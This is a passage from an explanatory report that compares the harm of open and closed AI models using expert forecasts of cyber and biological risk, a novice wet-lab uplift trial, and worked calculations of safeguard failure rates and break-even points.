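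The simulated experts had almost the opposite problem, because their estimates made AI appear to reduce the risk in two of the scenarios. One reason was that Claude often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the researchers used for the world without AI, which removed some extreme outcomes and lowered the mean. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

The estimates had to rely on judgement because there are so few past incidents to count. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points to a precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses expert estimates to assess the risks of nuclear power plants.

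Anterola and colleagues include safeguards through their exposure factors. Their totals all scale with an estimate that cybercrime does $500 billion of damage a year, which has a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Dividing one model's harm by another's cancels this tenfold uncertainty, but not the uncertainty about the exposure factors.

They also calculate that keeping the added harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would require safeguards that cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what it would be through a public API. They assume about 58 percent for a filtered API. But a model could miss the 1.5 percent target by a wide margin and still do less harm than an open model of similar ability.

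Uplift is uncertain in their model too. They estimate the chance that an AI-assisted criminal gang takes over a company's network in two ways. Mythos Preview's results in AISI's simulated attack give 60 percent, while multiplying separate estimates for each step gives 8.4 percent. They use the 60 percent figure and acknowledge that they can't yet explain the sevenfold difference. If the uplift estimate for one AI model were wrong by that much and the other's were not, r would change by a factor of seven.

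### Forecasts of biological attacks

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters about how much safeguards would help. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts for a world in which AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus. The median forecast of risk rose from 0.3 to 1.25 percent, then fell to 0.4 percent if governments required the best models to be closed and protected against bypasses, and companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these safeguards would cut the added risk from 0.95 to 0.1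 percentage points, or by about 89 percent.

The remaining 11 percent is not q, because the forecast combines closed weights, safeguards and DNA screening, and screening would also stop some people who don't use AI. If screening alone halved the added risk, for example, closed weights and safeguards would have to let through about 21 percent of what was left.

Such forecasts can vary widely. In a later survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005 percent and another quarter were at or above 1 percent, at least 200 times as high.

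The same forecasters predicted the result of a laboratory trial by the non-profit Active Site, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic tasks in molecular biology. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025, including some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The median forecast was that 12 percent would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. In fact, 6.6 percent (about five people) succeeded without AI and 5.2 percent (about four) with it.

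So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out that AI doubled the success rate, and today's models are much more capable. Forecasters expected more practical help from AI than this trial found, but they have also underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In the 2025 survey, most participants thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, although OpenAI's o3 could already do so.

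Parry and colleagues also asked how the forecasts would change if a future trial found more uplift. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median forecast chance of an outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If 50 percent succeeded with AI, it rose to 1.3 percent. If an open model produced the first result and a closed model the second, the added risks would be 0.4 and 1 percentage points, so r would be 2.5 and the break-even rate 40 percent. This comparison is rough because the survey asked about AI in general, not about two competing models.

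### What an estimate should report

An estimate should state what its failure rate counts, since 5 percent of requests, 5 percent of tasks and 5 percent of attackers over three months can describe very different safeguards. It should give the range and mean as well as the most likely value, because a small chance of complete failure can account for most of the harm. It should also give the break-even rate and name the assumption that would most easily reverse the result.

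For novices who need a model to carry out all of AISI's 32-step attack, r is 6.5 and the break-even rate is 15 percent when Kimi K3 is the open model. Suppose testing suggests that between 1 and 50 percent of these novices would get past the closed model's safeguards within three months, with the probability spread evenly on a log scale. The mean failure rate is then 12.5 percent. If equal numbers of people use each model and monitoring stops nobody, the closed model does about 0.8 times as much harm as the open one.

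That result depends heavily on Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts, which are far too few to distinguish a true success rate of 10 percent from one of 8 or 5 percent. If the true rate were 8 percent, the two models would do about equal harm, and if it were 5 percent, the closed model would do 1.6 times as much.
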